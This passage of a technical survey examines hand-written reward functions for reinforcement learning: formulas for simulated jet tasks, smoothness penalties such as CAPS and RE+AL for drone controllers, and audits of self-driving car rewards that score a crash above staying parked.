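They offer no measurements to support the thesis, though the spread of marks among test pilots and examiners makes it plausible. Written standards can also conflict. The US military specification MIL-STD-1797A offers six methods for judging how an aircraft's nose responds to the stick in the short term, and *A Comparison of the Neal-Smith and ωspΤθ2, ςsp, τθ Flying Qualities Criteria* reports that they often give conflicting results. But those methods judge the aircraft, and Bewley and colleagues are concerned with how somebody flies it.

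### The simulator and the tasks

The program flies one of the simulator's two jets, and the other, the reference jet, serves as a target. At each step the program receives 37 numbers describing the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of both jets, and it sets four controls: pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. A simplified physics model with gravity and air resistance calculates the resulting motion. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account with two co-authors from the defence company Thales, does not claim that the simulator is realistic.

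The program can change its commands only about once a second. Engineers who had worked on aerospace simulation and control helped the researchers define 30 features that describe a flight, such as distance, bank angle and g-force. The features for rates of turn compare the aircraft's attitude at one step with its attitude at the next, about a second later, so they miss any wobble that begins and ends in between.

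There are three tasks:

- **Follow.** The reference jet flies straight and level at constant speed, in the opposite direction to the program's jet at the start. The program has 20 steps, or about 20 seconds, to turn round, join the other jet's path and stay on it. This is a very simple kind of formation flying.
- **Chase.** Random control inputs send the reference jet on an erratic course. For 20 steps, the program has to keep it in view at a suitable distance without dropping below a safe altitude.
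- **Land.** The reference jet marks the ideal touchdown position, which is in the middle of the runway at zero altitude with the nose slightly up. The program's jet starts at a random height, attitude and sideways offset from which a landing is always physically possible. The attempt ends when the jet passes the touchdown point, or after 25 steps.

### The three formulas

Each formula adds up penalties and puts a minus sign in front. The shortest is the one for Follow:

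R = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error)

Distance is the straight-line gap between the jets. Closing speed is negative when the gap is shrinking, so approaching earns a small bonus and falling behind brings a small penalty. Over a whole flight, these speeds add up to roughly the final distance minus the starting distance, so a jet gains almost nothing by repeatedly dropping back and catching up. Up error is the angle between the upward directions of the two jets. Since the reference jet flies level, an up error of zero means the program's jet is level too.

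For Chase the formula is

R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The first term measures how far the gap is from an ideal distance of 20, in either direction. Line-of-sight error is the angle between the jet's nose and the direction to the other jet. Roll is the size of the bank angle, left or right. The last term is a fixed penalty for each step below the safe altitude.

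The distance term penalizes being too close and being too far equally, so a jet at a distance of 5 loses as much reward as one at 35, though only the nearer jet is in danger of a collision. A pilot might well want a steeper penalty for being too close.

The formula for Land has fifteen terms. The reward at each step is minus the sum of these penalties:

| Penalty | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.05 × sideways offset | Distance to the left or right of the runway's centre line |
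| 0.05 × altitude | Height above the ground |
| 1 × heading error | Difference in heading from the ideal touchdown position |
| 1 × roll | Bank angle |
| 0.5 × pitch error | Difference in nose angle from the ideal touchdown position |
| 0.25 × yaw rate | Change in heading since the last step |
| 0.25 × roll rate | Change in bank angle since the last step |
| 0.25 × pitch rate | Change in nose angle since the last step |
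| 0.1 × g-force | Current g-force |
| 0.025 × thrust | Current engine thrust |
| 0.05 × change in thrust | Change since the last step |
| 1 if horizontal distance has grown | Moving away from the touchdown point |
| 2 if altitude has risen | Climbing |
| 1 if sideways offset is above 10 | Being far from the centre line |
| 10 if altitude is below 0.6 | Touching the ground before the runway |

The formula has no term for time, but it penalises nearly every step, so a jet that reaches the runway sooner collects fewer penalties. Bewley and colleagues (2022) note that negative rewards encourage a program to end an attempt early. The formula also penalises every step of a climb, so a pilot who has to climb to break off a bad approach would lose points for what may be the right decision. The climb penalty does no harm where a landing is always possible, but it would be a serious fault in a formula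 for scoring trainees.

### How the Chase formula ranks two flights

Here are two invented flights, with averages per step. Both stay above the safe altitude.

| Invented flight | Distance error | Line-of-sight error | Roll | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −(10 + 2 + 5) = −17 |
| Gentle | 14 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −(14 + 3 + 1) = −18 |

The aggressive flight scores one point more per step, or 20 points more over the whole chase. If we replace the roll weight of 5 with w, the reward per step is −(12 + w) for the aggressive flight and −(17 + 0.2w) for the gentle one. The two are equal at w = 6.25, and the gentle flight scores higher when w is above that. At w = 7, the rewards are −19 for the aggressive flight and −18.4 for the gentle one.

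The list of features gives no units. If the angles are in radians, the aggressive jet banks at about 57 degrees on average and the gentle one at about 11. Most people could easily tell such flights apart, yet raising one weight from 5 to 7 changes which one scores higher.

Changing the ideal distance can also change which flight scores better. Suppose the aggressive jet stays 30 units behind its target and the gentle one stays 34 units behind. If the ideal distance were 31 instead of 20, their distance errors would be 1 and 3 and their total penalties would be 8 and 7, so the gentle flight would score better with the roll weight still at 5.

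The Chase formula also leaves out most of what people mean by smoothness. It has no term for rates of turn, g-force or changes in thrust, all of which appear in the Land formula. Its roll term penalises being banked rather than rolling abruptly. If one jet held a bank of 0.5 to the left throughout and another flipped between 0.5 left and 0.5 right every second, they would get the same score as long as their distances and line-of-sight errors matched. The roll-rate term in Land would deduct an extra 0.25 per step from the second jet's score.

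Bewley and colleagues use the Chase task to illustrate the trade-off between quick response and smooth flight, but the task's reward formula mainly covers quick response. It penalizes a slow response, which increases the distance and line-of-sight errors, but may not penalize a jerky one.

Other engineers have found that such omissions affect what a program learns. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) reports that learned policies often settle on bang-bang control, in which the commands jump between extremes. Bang-bang control wears out the machinery that moves the control surfaces and can work worse in practice than in simulation, so the paper's reward formula penalises rapid changes of command.

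In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) describe training a program at Turkish Aerospace to return a simulated jet trainer to level flight from a dangerous attitude. Their first formula rewarded only the correct bank angle and flight-path angle, and the program's commands oscillated, so they added a penalty for changing the commands. Increasing the penalty's weight made the commands smoother, but when the weight was too high, the program stopped acting at all.

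They then noticed that the recoveries often involved negative g-forces, which press a pilot up against the straps. No term in the formula measured these forces. They changed the training to end any attempt that went below −2g. From a nose-up start, the program now learned to stay upside down until the flight path was back to level, and then roll upright. Each correction came after somebody looked at the flights and saw a fault that the formula did not account for.

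The Chase formula may not have produced equally bad flying. The paper that used it reports that the resulting flights looked reasonable, and a program that can change its commands only once a second has fewer chances to jitter.

### The cliff at altitude 50

At an altitude of 51, the aggressive flight scores −17 per step. At 49 it scores −117. Losing those two units of height lowers the score as much as being 100 units further from the ideal distance. The formula makes no other distinction between heights, so 49 is penalized the same as 1, and 51 is scored the same as 5,000. A jet diving steeply through 51 gets the same altitude score as one flying level there, although only the diving jet will be in danger a second later.

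A pilot watching the flights at 49 and 51 would probably see little difference between them, so this penalty is an odd model of handling. It is defensible as a model of a rule, since an examiner enforcing a minimum altitude might fail the first flight and pass the second. Even so, the rule isn't absolute, because a large enough reduction in distance error can outweigh the penalty.

A cliff also gives a learning program no penalty for approaching the edge until it goes over. Bewley and colleagues' program partly makes up for this by planning ten steps ahead, so a drop below 50 can count against a plan before it happens. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes another solution, from a contest in which programs flew simulated F-16s against each other. A jet that sank below 1,000 feet lost the fight, but the designers made the penalty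 rise gradually from well above that height. It is about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and almost 4, its maximum, at 1,200. A program that drifts downwards therefore loses reward while it still has room to recover. However, the slope needs more hand-picked numbers than a cliff, because somebody has to choose its centre and steepness.

### Does it matter which formula one picks?

Bewley and colleagues spent several hours making sure the three formulas produced flights that looked reasonable. They describe the results as a few of many equally reasonable alternatives. They say they want to learn rewards from people's preferences because this work was difficult and seemed arbitrary.

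Several hours is not much work, however. Pilots' time is also expensive, and the researchers decided against collecting real preferences because of the cost and logistics. If many formulas are equally reasonable, an engineer could pick one and move on. Their argument holds only if the choice of formula affects something people care about.

Some evidence suggests it often doesn't. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) trained programs to fly aerobatics such as loops and barrel rolls in simulated jets. They gave each manoeuvre its own weights, with a high weight on flight-path angle for the loop and on bank angle for the barrel roll. But they found that an exhaustive search over the learning algorithm's settings could produce equally capable programs from different weights. Such a search took up to a week, so they mostly adjusted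 the weights instead.

That finding may not carry over to Chase. Cilan and colleagues scored each flight against a target trajectory, which they took from a test pilot's flight or constructed themselves. A flight that follows the target exactly has no tracking error, so it gets the best possible tracking score whatever the weights. Weights matter when reducing one penalty increases another. This happens all the time in Chase, because a jet has to bank to turn after its target.

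Studies outside aviation differ on how much the exact weights matter. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026), a study of heated fluid flow, reports that making either of two smoothness weights ten times larger or smaller hardly affected how well the controller did its main job. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied one weight at a time for a simulated human arm and found that performance was more sensitive to the weights. With one measure of effort, a low weight on distance left the arm unable to reach a moving target, but with another measure the distance weight was much less critical. An engineer therefore can't assume that a safe range for one weight will still hold after the other terms change.

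Even in Chase, some details seem not to matter much. One reward learned by Bewley and colleagues' method had no rule for the ideal distance of 20, yet the program trained on it scored slightly better on the published formula than a program trained directly on that formula.

Acceptable flights can still differ in style. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* describes two policies, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, trained with separate hand-written rewards. The main difference was that the aggressive policy earned more for aiming at an opponent from close range, while the conservative one earned the same at any distance within range. The aggressive policy learned to seek the most damaging shots at the risk of a counter-attack, and the conservative one learned to hold an attacking position even when it scored little. A third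 policy, whose reward drew on advice from fighter pilots, tried to get into a controlling position behind the opponent. The finished program switched among the three during a fight, so the designers did not have to decide which style was best.

So a wide range of weights will probably do for a program that only has to fly acceptably. Scoring people is harder because it requires a ranking even when every flight is acceptable. If two trainees flew the invented chases, the one who banked harder would come first with a roll weight of 5 and second with a weight of 7. Watching the flights each weight produces would not show which weight is right if both produce reasonable flights. An arbitrary choice would then decide the ranking, which gives the researchers a better argument for learned rewards than the hours they spent on tuning.

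Learning the reward from pilots' preferences would not remove every such choice, because the reward could use only the 30 features that engineers helped to define. If a pilot disliked a vibration too brief for any feature to capture, the reward model would have to attribute the dislike to something else.

No real pilots took part in the work on the three tasks. The researchers wrote the formulas and judged the flights themselves, then used the formulas in place of pilots to choose between pairs of flights. In the main experiments, the flight with the higher return always won, so under the Chase formula the aggressive flight would beat the gentle one every time. Each task therefore had a single artificial expert with one exact standard. Such experiments can show whether a program recovers a known standard, but they can't test the thesis that real experts have no unambiguous standard.

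The USAF Test Pilot School checked two formulas for measuring an aircraft's pitch response, including the control anticipation parameter, against the opinions of pilots who flew approaches and landings in an F-16 with adjustable responses. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (2024), reports experiments with real human feedback on four benchmark tasks, which preceded the aircraft work. It lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

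## Making drone controllers both smooth and responsive

The program that flew the simulated jets could change its commands only about once a second. A racing drone's controller sets the power of four motors hundreds of times a second, and at that rate jerky commands can burn out the motors. Each sudden change makes a motor draw extra current, which heats its wires. If their insulation fails, the motor short-circuits. Engineers can therefore measure part of the harm from rough control in amperes, which ought to make smoothness easier to define for a drone than for a jet.

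*Neuroflight* (Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros, 2019) replaced the usual PID controller in a drone's software with a small neural network trained in simulation. The pilot requests a rate of rotation about each of three axes, and the controller sets the motors to match it. Tracking error is the difference between the requested and actual rates, in degrees per second. A PID controller calculates its commands from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. When the network's reward measured only tracking error, the network never stopped correcting itself and its commands oscillated, so the reward also had to include smoothness.

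### Neuroflight's five reward components

The Neuroflight reward eventually had five components, which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, set out in full. Each motor command runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power), and the reward at each step is the sum of these terms:

| Component | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | −100 × the largest change in any motor's command since the last step | Steady commands |
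| Economy | 1,000 × (1 − the average command), paid only while the tracking error is within a set band | Low power once on target |
| Progress | Previous tracking error − current tracking error | Approaching the requested rotation |
| Upper limit | −1,000,000,000 × the total amount by which commands exceed 1 | Asking no more than full power |
| Lower limit | −1,000,000,000 × the number of motors set to 0 while the pilot requests a rotation | Keeping every motor running |

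A jump of 0.1 in one motor's command reduces the reward by 10 points. Raising the average command by 0.01 while the drone is on target has the same effect. Exceeding full power by one thousandth on a single motor brings a penalty of a million points, which is more than the economy term can provide in a thousand steps. The progress terms add up to the starting error minus the final error, so the lasting reward for staying on target comes from the economy term, which rewards low power and does not depend on how precisely the drone tracks within the target band.

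Koch and colleagues found it hard to balance such terms. They had also tried penalising jerk, or the number of oscillations. They warn that this can produce a slow square wave, which switches less often but may still jump just as far, unless the reward also penalises the size of the swings.

### From the simulator to the real drone

Mysore and colleagues report that the five-part reward consistently gave smooth control in simulation, but on a real racing drone the motor commands oscillated up to about 330 times a second. The drone drew 22.87 amperes on average, compared with 8.07 with a PID controller, and the motors overheated. Only one of the dozens of networks trained this way was controllable in the air. Neuroflight's *Releases* page warns that tight tracking makes the motors extremely hot and that nobody should fly with this controller for long.

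Mysore and colleagues blame the reward more than the simulator. In the simulator, they replayed the motor commands from 160 half-second pieces of recorded flight. After 0.003 seconds, or about two control steps, the simulated drone's rotation differed from the real one's by only about 3 degrees per second. They argue that a controller that receives new measurements at every step should cope with an error that small. They think the designers had tuned the reward so closely to one simulator and one network that small changes in either could make training fail.

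A fault in the simulator can also cause oscillation. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a small fixed-wing drone, which flew steadily in simulation but oscillated in real flight. They first reduced the simulated aircraft's natural damping, which helped only somewhat. They had estimated the delay between a command and its effect at 10 milliseconds. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds almost eliminated the oscillations, although they believe the real delay is far shorter.

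### Penalising the policy instead of the reward

Many reinforcement learning programs learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action, then adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates. A smoothness term in the reward can therefore affect the policy only through this estimate, which may be wrong. But the program can calculate whether the policy's commands change abruptly from the policy itself, without the estimate.

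Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea and called it Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. It leaves the reward alone and subtracts two penalties from the quantity that the program maximises when it adjusts the policy:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_t+1)‖

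L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

J is the usual training objective, π(s) is the set of commands the policy gives in state s, and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two sets of commands. The designer chooses the weights λ_T and λ_S.

The temporal penalty, L_T, measures how far apart the policy's commands are for two successive states from a simulated flight. It is nearly the same quantity as Neuroflight's smoothness term, but the program can now calculate exactly how each adjustment to the network would change it.

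L_S is the spatial penalty. The program adds a little random noise to one state to get s̄_t, a state the drone might have measured instead, and compares the commands for the two. This penalty matters because a policy can give smooth commands in a simulation with little noise and still change them sharply in response to tiny differences in its input, which a real gyroscope produces all the time. Mysore and colleagues expected the temporal penalty to be enough where the simulator was accurate, and the spatial one to help on a real drone.

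Using a filter to smooth the output of a network trained as before can make control worse. In tests on a toy problem, some filters made the commands overshoot and oscillate, and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned how the system responds to its commands, and a filter changes that response.

### What CAPS gained and lost in flight

To compare controllers, Mysore and colleagues needed a number for smoothness. They split the command signal into its component frequencies, multiplied the strength of each by its frequency and took a scaled average:

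Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + M_n f_n)

M is the amplitude of each component, f is its frequency, n is the number of components and f_s is the number of samples per second. A ripple at 300 cycles a second counts ten times as much as an equally large ripple at 30. Higher scores mean rougher commands, so the score appears in the tables as "roughness".

CAPS lowered roughness in all 16 combinations of four standard simulated tasks and four learning algorithms. Average reward fell in nine combinations and rose in seven. Mysore and colleagues then flew the racing drone with one reward for low tracking error and another for maintaining a minimum thrust. They had to add the thrust reward because the simulator did not capture the drone's need to hold itself up. The CAPS figures are averages over ten networks, while the Neuroflight figures come from its single best network.

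| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current in flight (amperes) | Roughness in flight (× 1,000) | Roughness in simulation (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Best Neuroflight network | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 | 3.23 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 | 0.056 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 | 0.021 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 | 0.021 |

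Mysore and colleagues report that CAPS used almost 80 per cent less power and was 96 per cent smoother than the best Neuroflight network, which was overheating its motors. Compared with the PID controller, CAPS used about 40 per cent less current and was 60 per cent less rough. Its tracking error was about 79 per cent higher than Neuroflight's and 85 per cent higher than PID's. Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable for real flight, and every network trained with CAPS was fit to fly.

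Judging by the last column, much of Neuroflight's roughness was already present in the simulator, where no motor could overheat. The Neuroflight network was about eleven times as rough as PID in simulation, and both became roughly a third rougher on the real drone. CAPS networks became nearly eight times as rough, but they started from such a low level that they were still the smoothest in the air.

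### Keeping smoothness in the reward

The companion framework from the same group, RE+AL, keeps smoothness in the reward. It gives each step three scores between 0 and 1 for tracking, changing the motor commands as little as possible, and keeping each motor near 34 per cent power, the average the drone needed to hover. The reward is the cube root of the product of these scores.

Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average as three scores of 0.7, but the cube root of their product is only 0.46, compared with 0.7 for the three equal scores. A policy rewarded by the cube root therefore can't make up for very rough commands with excellent tracking, whereas it could under a weighted sum.

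In flight, RE+AL networks averaged a tracking error of 4.20 degrees per second and drew 5.86 amperes. They beat PID and Neuroflight on both measures, and every network could fly. CAPS drew one ampere less but had more than twice the tracking error. Including smoothness in the reward can evidently work well, at least when the rest of the design suits it. It is unclear how much the multiplication contributed, because Mysore and colleagues also gave the network more information, including its own last command, and trained it on requests that changed continuously, as a pilot's do.

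RE+AL has no explicit weights, but its designers still affect how much tracking counts when they choose the error at which the tracking score falls to zero. They chose 300 degrees per second, so an error of 30 gets a score of 0.9, the same as changing every motor's command by 0.1. If they had chosen 100, the same error would get 0.7, and tracking would count for more.

The group's two papers also measure smoothness differently. *How to Train your Quadrotor* reports that the main oscillation's frequency fell from about 330 to 130 cycles a second and that the oscillation became much weaker. The CAPS paper calls peak frequency a poor measure, because a network's commands can be rough at many frequencies without a distinct peak.

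*What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of encouraging a palm-sized drone to fly smoothly while following a figure of eight at three speeds. Most versions added a smoothness reward to the task reward, while two limited or filtered the commands instead. The researchers searched for the best settings for each form of reward. The figures are the average distance from the path in centimetres.

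| What the designer penalises or limits | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in command since the last step | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Size of the command | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Acceleration of the drone | 18.3 | 32.9 | Failed |
| Jerk of the drone | 2.4 | 4.7 | Failed |
| Snap, the rate at which jerk changes | 2.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Commands beyond a limit, by cutting them off | 3.5 | 7.7 | 31.0 |
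| Fast changes in command, by filtering them | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Of the forms tested, penalising changes in command gave the best tracking at every speed. The test did not rank them by how smoothly the drone flew.

Chen and colleagues also varied the weight on the winning term. With a weight of 0.2, some of the fast flights failed. Larger weights made the drone less agile and worsened its tracking, and they settled on 0.4. They also found that giving the network its previous command as an input slightly worsened tracking in simulation, although Mysore and colleagues considered that information important for learning smooth control.

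### A simpler reward for fixed-wing drones

If the training method can take care of smoothness, the reward may be able to do less. Bøhn and colleagues tried this on a fixed-wing drone weighing 3.8 kilograms. They used CAPS instead of a reward term for steady commands, and paid a sparse reward, meaning one that is zero except when the drone meets certain conditions:

- 0.5 if the roll angle is within 3 degrees of the target
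- 0.5 if the pitch angle is within 3 degrees of the target
- 0.167 if the roll angle is changing by no more than 4.3 degrees per second
- 0.167 if the pitch angle is changing by no more than 4.3 degrees per second

They report that sparse rewards led to faster learning and better final performance than shaped ones. Sparse rewards usually provide little to learn from early in training, because most attempts receive no reward. Their training method reduces this problem by reusing failed attempts, treating the attitude the drone reached as if it had been the target. The advantage of sparse rewards may therefore depend on that method.

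The controller needed only three minutes of simulated flight data to become fit to fly. In Norway in September 2021, it flew about as well as a standard PID autopilot on one calm day and one day with winds averaging 12.5 metres per second. Its commands were 2 per cent rougher than the autopilot's in a roll manoeuvre and 44 per cent rougher in a pitch manoeuvre, as measured by Sm. It also tended to settle slightly off its target. The reward is the same for an error of 0.1 degrees as for one of 2.9, which may be part of the reason, but shaped rewards did not fully fix the problem either.

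This reward is easier to read than Neuroflight's, but it still contains four weights and four limits. The last two conditions also reward the drone for rotating slowly, so part of the trade-off between smooth and quick flight remains in the reward. CAPS added two more weights, 0.05 for the temporal penalty and 0.1 for the spatial one. The researchers added a third penalty of their own, with a weight of 0.0001, to discourage large movements of the control surfaces.

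### Who chooses the penalty?

Neural controllers have since become easier to use. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a module that runs them inside PX4, an open-source autopilot, on off-the-shelf flight-control boards. However, *SkyDreamer* (2025), which trains drones to race using a camera, reports that policies that are optimal in simulation can still overheat or even burn real motors. It adds a temporal penalty inspired by CAPS, with a weight of 0.002.

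That 0.002 isn't comparable with Bøhn and colleagues' 0.05, because the penalty competes with an estimate of future reward whose scale differs between projects.

Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, call choosing this weight a longstanding challenge and let the program set it. The engineer specifies how much a command may change in one step, based on how fast the aircraft's control surfaces can move, and the program adjusts the weight according to whether the policy keeps to that limit. They also put a filter between the network that chooses a pitch rate and the network that moves the control surface to achieve it. They add the filter before training so that the networks learn with it in place. They have tested the controller only in simulation.

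An actuator's limit is a better starting point than a guess, because an engineer can look it up or measure it. The limit would have been relevant to the YF-22, whose tail surfaces could not keep up with the commands. But an aircraft can jolt its passengers while staying within its actuators' limits, so those limits do not determine how smooth a flight should feel.

The designer also has to choose what to penalise. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalises second-order differences, which measure how much the change in command varies from one step to the next. Suppose one motor's command rises steadily through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while another's alternates between 0.1 and 0.2. Both commands change by 0.1 at every step, so CAPS's temporal penalty is the same for both. The second-order differences are zero for the steady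 rise and 0.2 in size for the alternation. The newer penalty therefore allows a steady, rapid response that CAPS would discourage.

The best penalty can depend on the goal. *Athena-WBC* (2026) compares several on simulated humanoid robots and finds that CAPS reduces tracking errors most, while a variant called Grad-CAPS suppresses jitter more consistently. With CAPS, only 584 of 4,319 movement clips had less high-frequency activity than with an existing controller. The paper tested only one CAPS weight, and a larger one might have given smoother movements and worse tracking.

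Researchers also disagree about why these penalties work. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop the spatial penalty. They prove that the temporal penalty also limits how much commands differ, on average, between states that lead to the same next state, and their experiments suggest that this also makes the policy less sensitive to noise. They increase the penalty gradually, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. In the 2020 drone flights, the temporal penalty alone left the commands about seven times as rough as both penalties together, but it was applied without this gradual increase. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) suggests that some earlier methods achieved their excellent results indirectly, by making the estimate of future reward smoother.

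Replacing the smoothness terms in the reward with a direct penalty on the commands leaves fewer terms to balance, and in the drone tests it produced a usable controller every time. But the designer still decides how much tracking accuracy to give up, and a score based on motor commands covers only part of how a drone handles. When the pilot of a RE+AL drone asked for a large change in yaw, the drone sometimes lurched in roll or pitch. The pilot recovered quickly and did not consider it a major problem. None of the three terms in the reward specifically measures such a lurch, but a person comparing two flights, as in later work on drone acrobatics, could rate the lurching flight lower without having to define the problem.

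## Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers who train self-driving cars, like drone engineers, must choose reward terms and weights, but a bad choice can also hurt people outside the vehicle. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely and asked the authors for details missing from the papers. They devised eight checks for a reward function, most of which need only the formula and some arithmetic.

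### Why good driving resists definition

Even progress towards the destination is hard to define. The obvious measure is the share of the route covered. If one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. The value of a partial trip also depends on why the passenger is travelling. Being stranded is worse for someone on the way to a chemist's for urgent medicine than for someone who wanted a snack.

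Obeying the law is even harder to score in a reward, because a driver who breaks it may pay a fine, lose days to a court case or go to prison, and these penalties have no obvious common unit. They also don't account for the burden on everyone else, including the police.

Someone also has to decide how much weight to give the interests of passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road. The right balance may differ from one region to the next. For example, one of the 19 papers includes a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane when it is free. Some US states require this, so the term measures legal compliance there, while elsewhere it only hints at driving style.

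Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the interests of the people a self-driving car affects. In practice, researchers train a policy, watch it drive and consider which parts of the reward function might have caused any bad behaviour. Official statistics are of limited help. California collects the number of miles that test cars drive between disengagements, which happen when the safety driver takes over or the automatic mode switches off. A safety driver who takes over early lowers this figure but prevents collisions, which raises the car's miles per collision. Both figures ignore comfort, fuel use and most other things that matter in a drive.

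### Rewarding hints instead of results

The first check is for reward shaping that might change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes or keep their distance from other vehicles. One penalised having the turn signal on. Another penalised any steering away from straight ahead in a task that involved driving round a roundabout.

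Such hints can do harm. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Nobody wants a car to stay in its lane for its own sake, so a program that gives up something else to do so may drive worse. A term for fuel cost differs because saving fuel is one of the things people want from a drive. It can also discourage a burst of acceleration that could avoid a collision, but if its weight is right, trading fuel against other goals makes the drive better overall.

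Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated the hints from the reward that measured success, or discussed a guarantee like the one Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Only one discussed the harm that shaping could do. It reported that a program trained on a racing game did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept the car in the middle of the track.

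Shaping can still help a program learn. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared a popular shaped reward, Roach, with a much simpler one in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Roach adds up scores for speed, position and heading, using hand-written rules to decide the right value for each. The simpler reward gives points only for the percentage of the route completed, reduces them for faults such as speeding, and ends the drive after a serious fault such as a collision. The figures below are driving scores, which are the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every fault. The batch size is the number of driving examples used for each adjustment to the policy.

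| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with hints | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion only | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped with small batches, but with the larger batches needed to train on much more data, the program trained on Roach learned poorly. On many routes it did not drive at all, because a stationary car still earned high rewards for position and heading. With the simple reward, Jaeger and colleagues could increase training to 300 million steps of driving, and the score rose to 64.

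### Crash or stay parked

The second check tests whether a reward formula ranks two drives the way nearly everybody would. Knox and colleagues imagined a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that never leaves its parking space, and assumed that anyone would choose the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards (collisions were impossible in the tenth task). Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

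| Reward designed for | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving by camera | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Motorway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Choosing manoeuvres for a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City streets with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
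| A racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but they expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall result. They also point out that nobody should hold the racing game to real-world safety standards. They print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but LeTS-Drive's formula gives about −2,342, and only that value fits the rest of their calculation.

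Under CARLA's original reward, a car can crash and still score well. The reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour gained, and subtracts 2 if the car ends up wholly in the other lane. It also subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. A car that covers 500 metres and reaches 60 km/h has 503 points. If it then swerves wholly into the other lane and crashes with maximum damage, it loses 2.00002 points. The penalty for the damage is equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

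A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the 500 points it could have earned on the second half of the route. Training on this formula therefore still discourages collisions. The fault matters when the only safe choice is not to drive, as in a snowstorm. Human drivers sometimes stay at home in such weather, but this formula would give even a drive that was certain to end in a crash a higher score than staying parked.

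### How many crashes a reward allows

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how risky driving would have to be before it scored no better than staying parked. Let p be the chance that a drive succeeds, and 1 − p the chance that it ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which

return for parking = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for crash

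Suppose a successful drive scores 100, a crash halfway −150 and staying parked 0. If p is the chance of a successful drive, the average score for driving is 100p − 150(1 − p), which equals 0 when p = 0.6. That is 1.5 successful drives for each crash. On a 1 km route, the successful drives cover 1.5 km and the crashed one 0.5 km, so the car crashes once every 2 km. If it crashes any less often than that, driving scores higher than staying parked.

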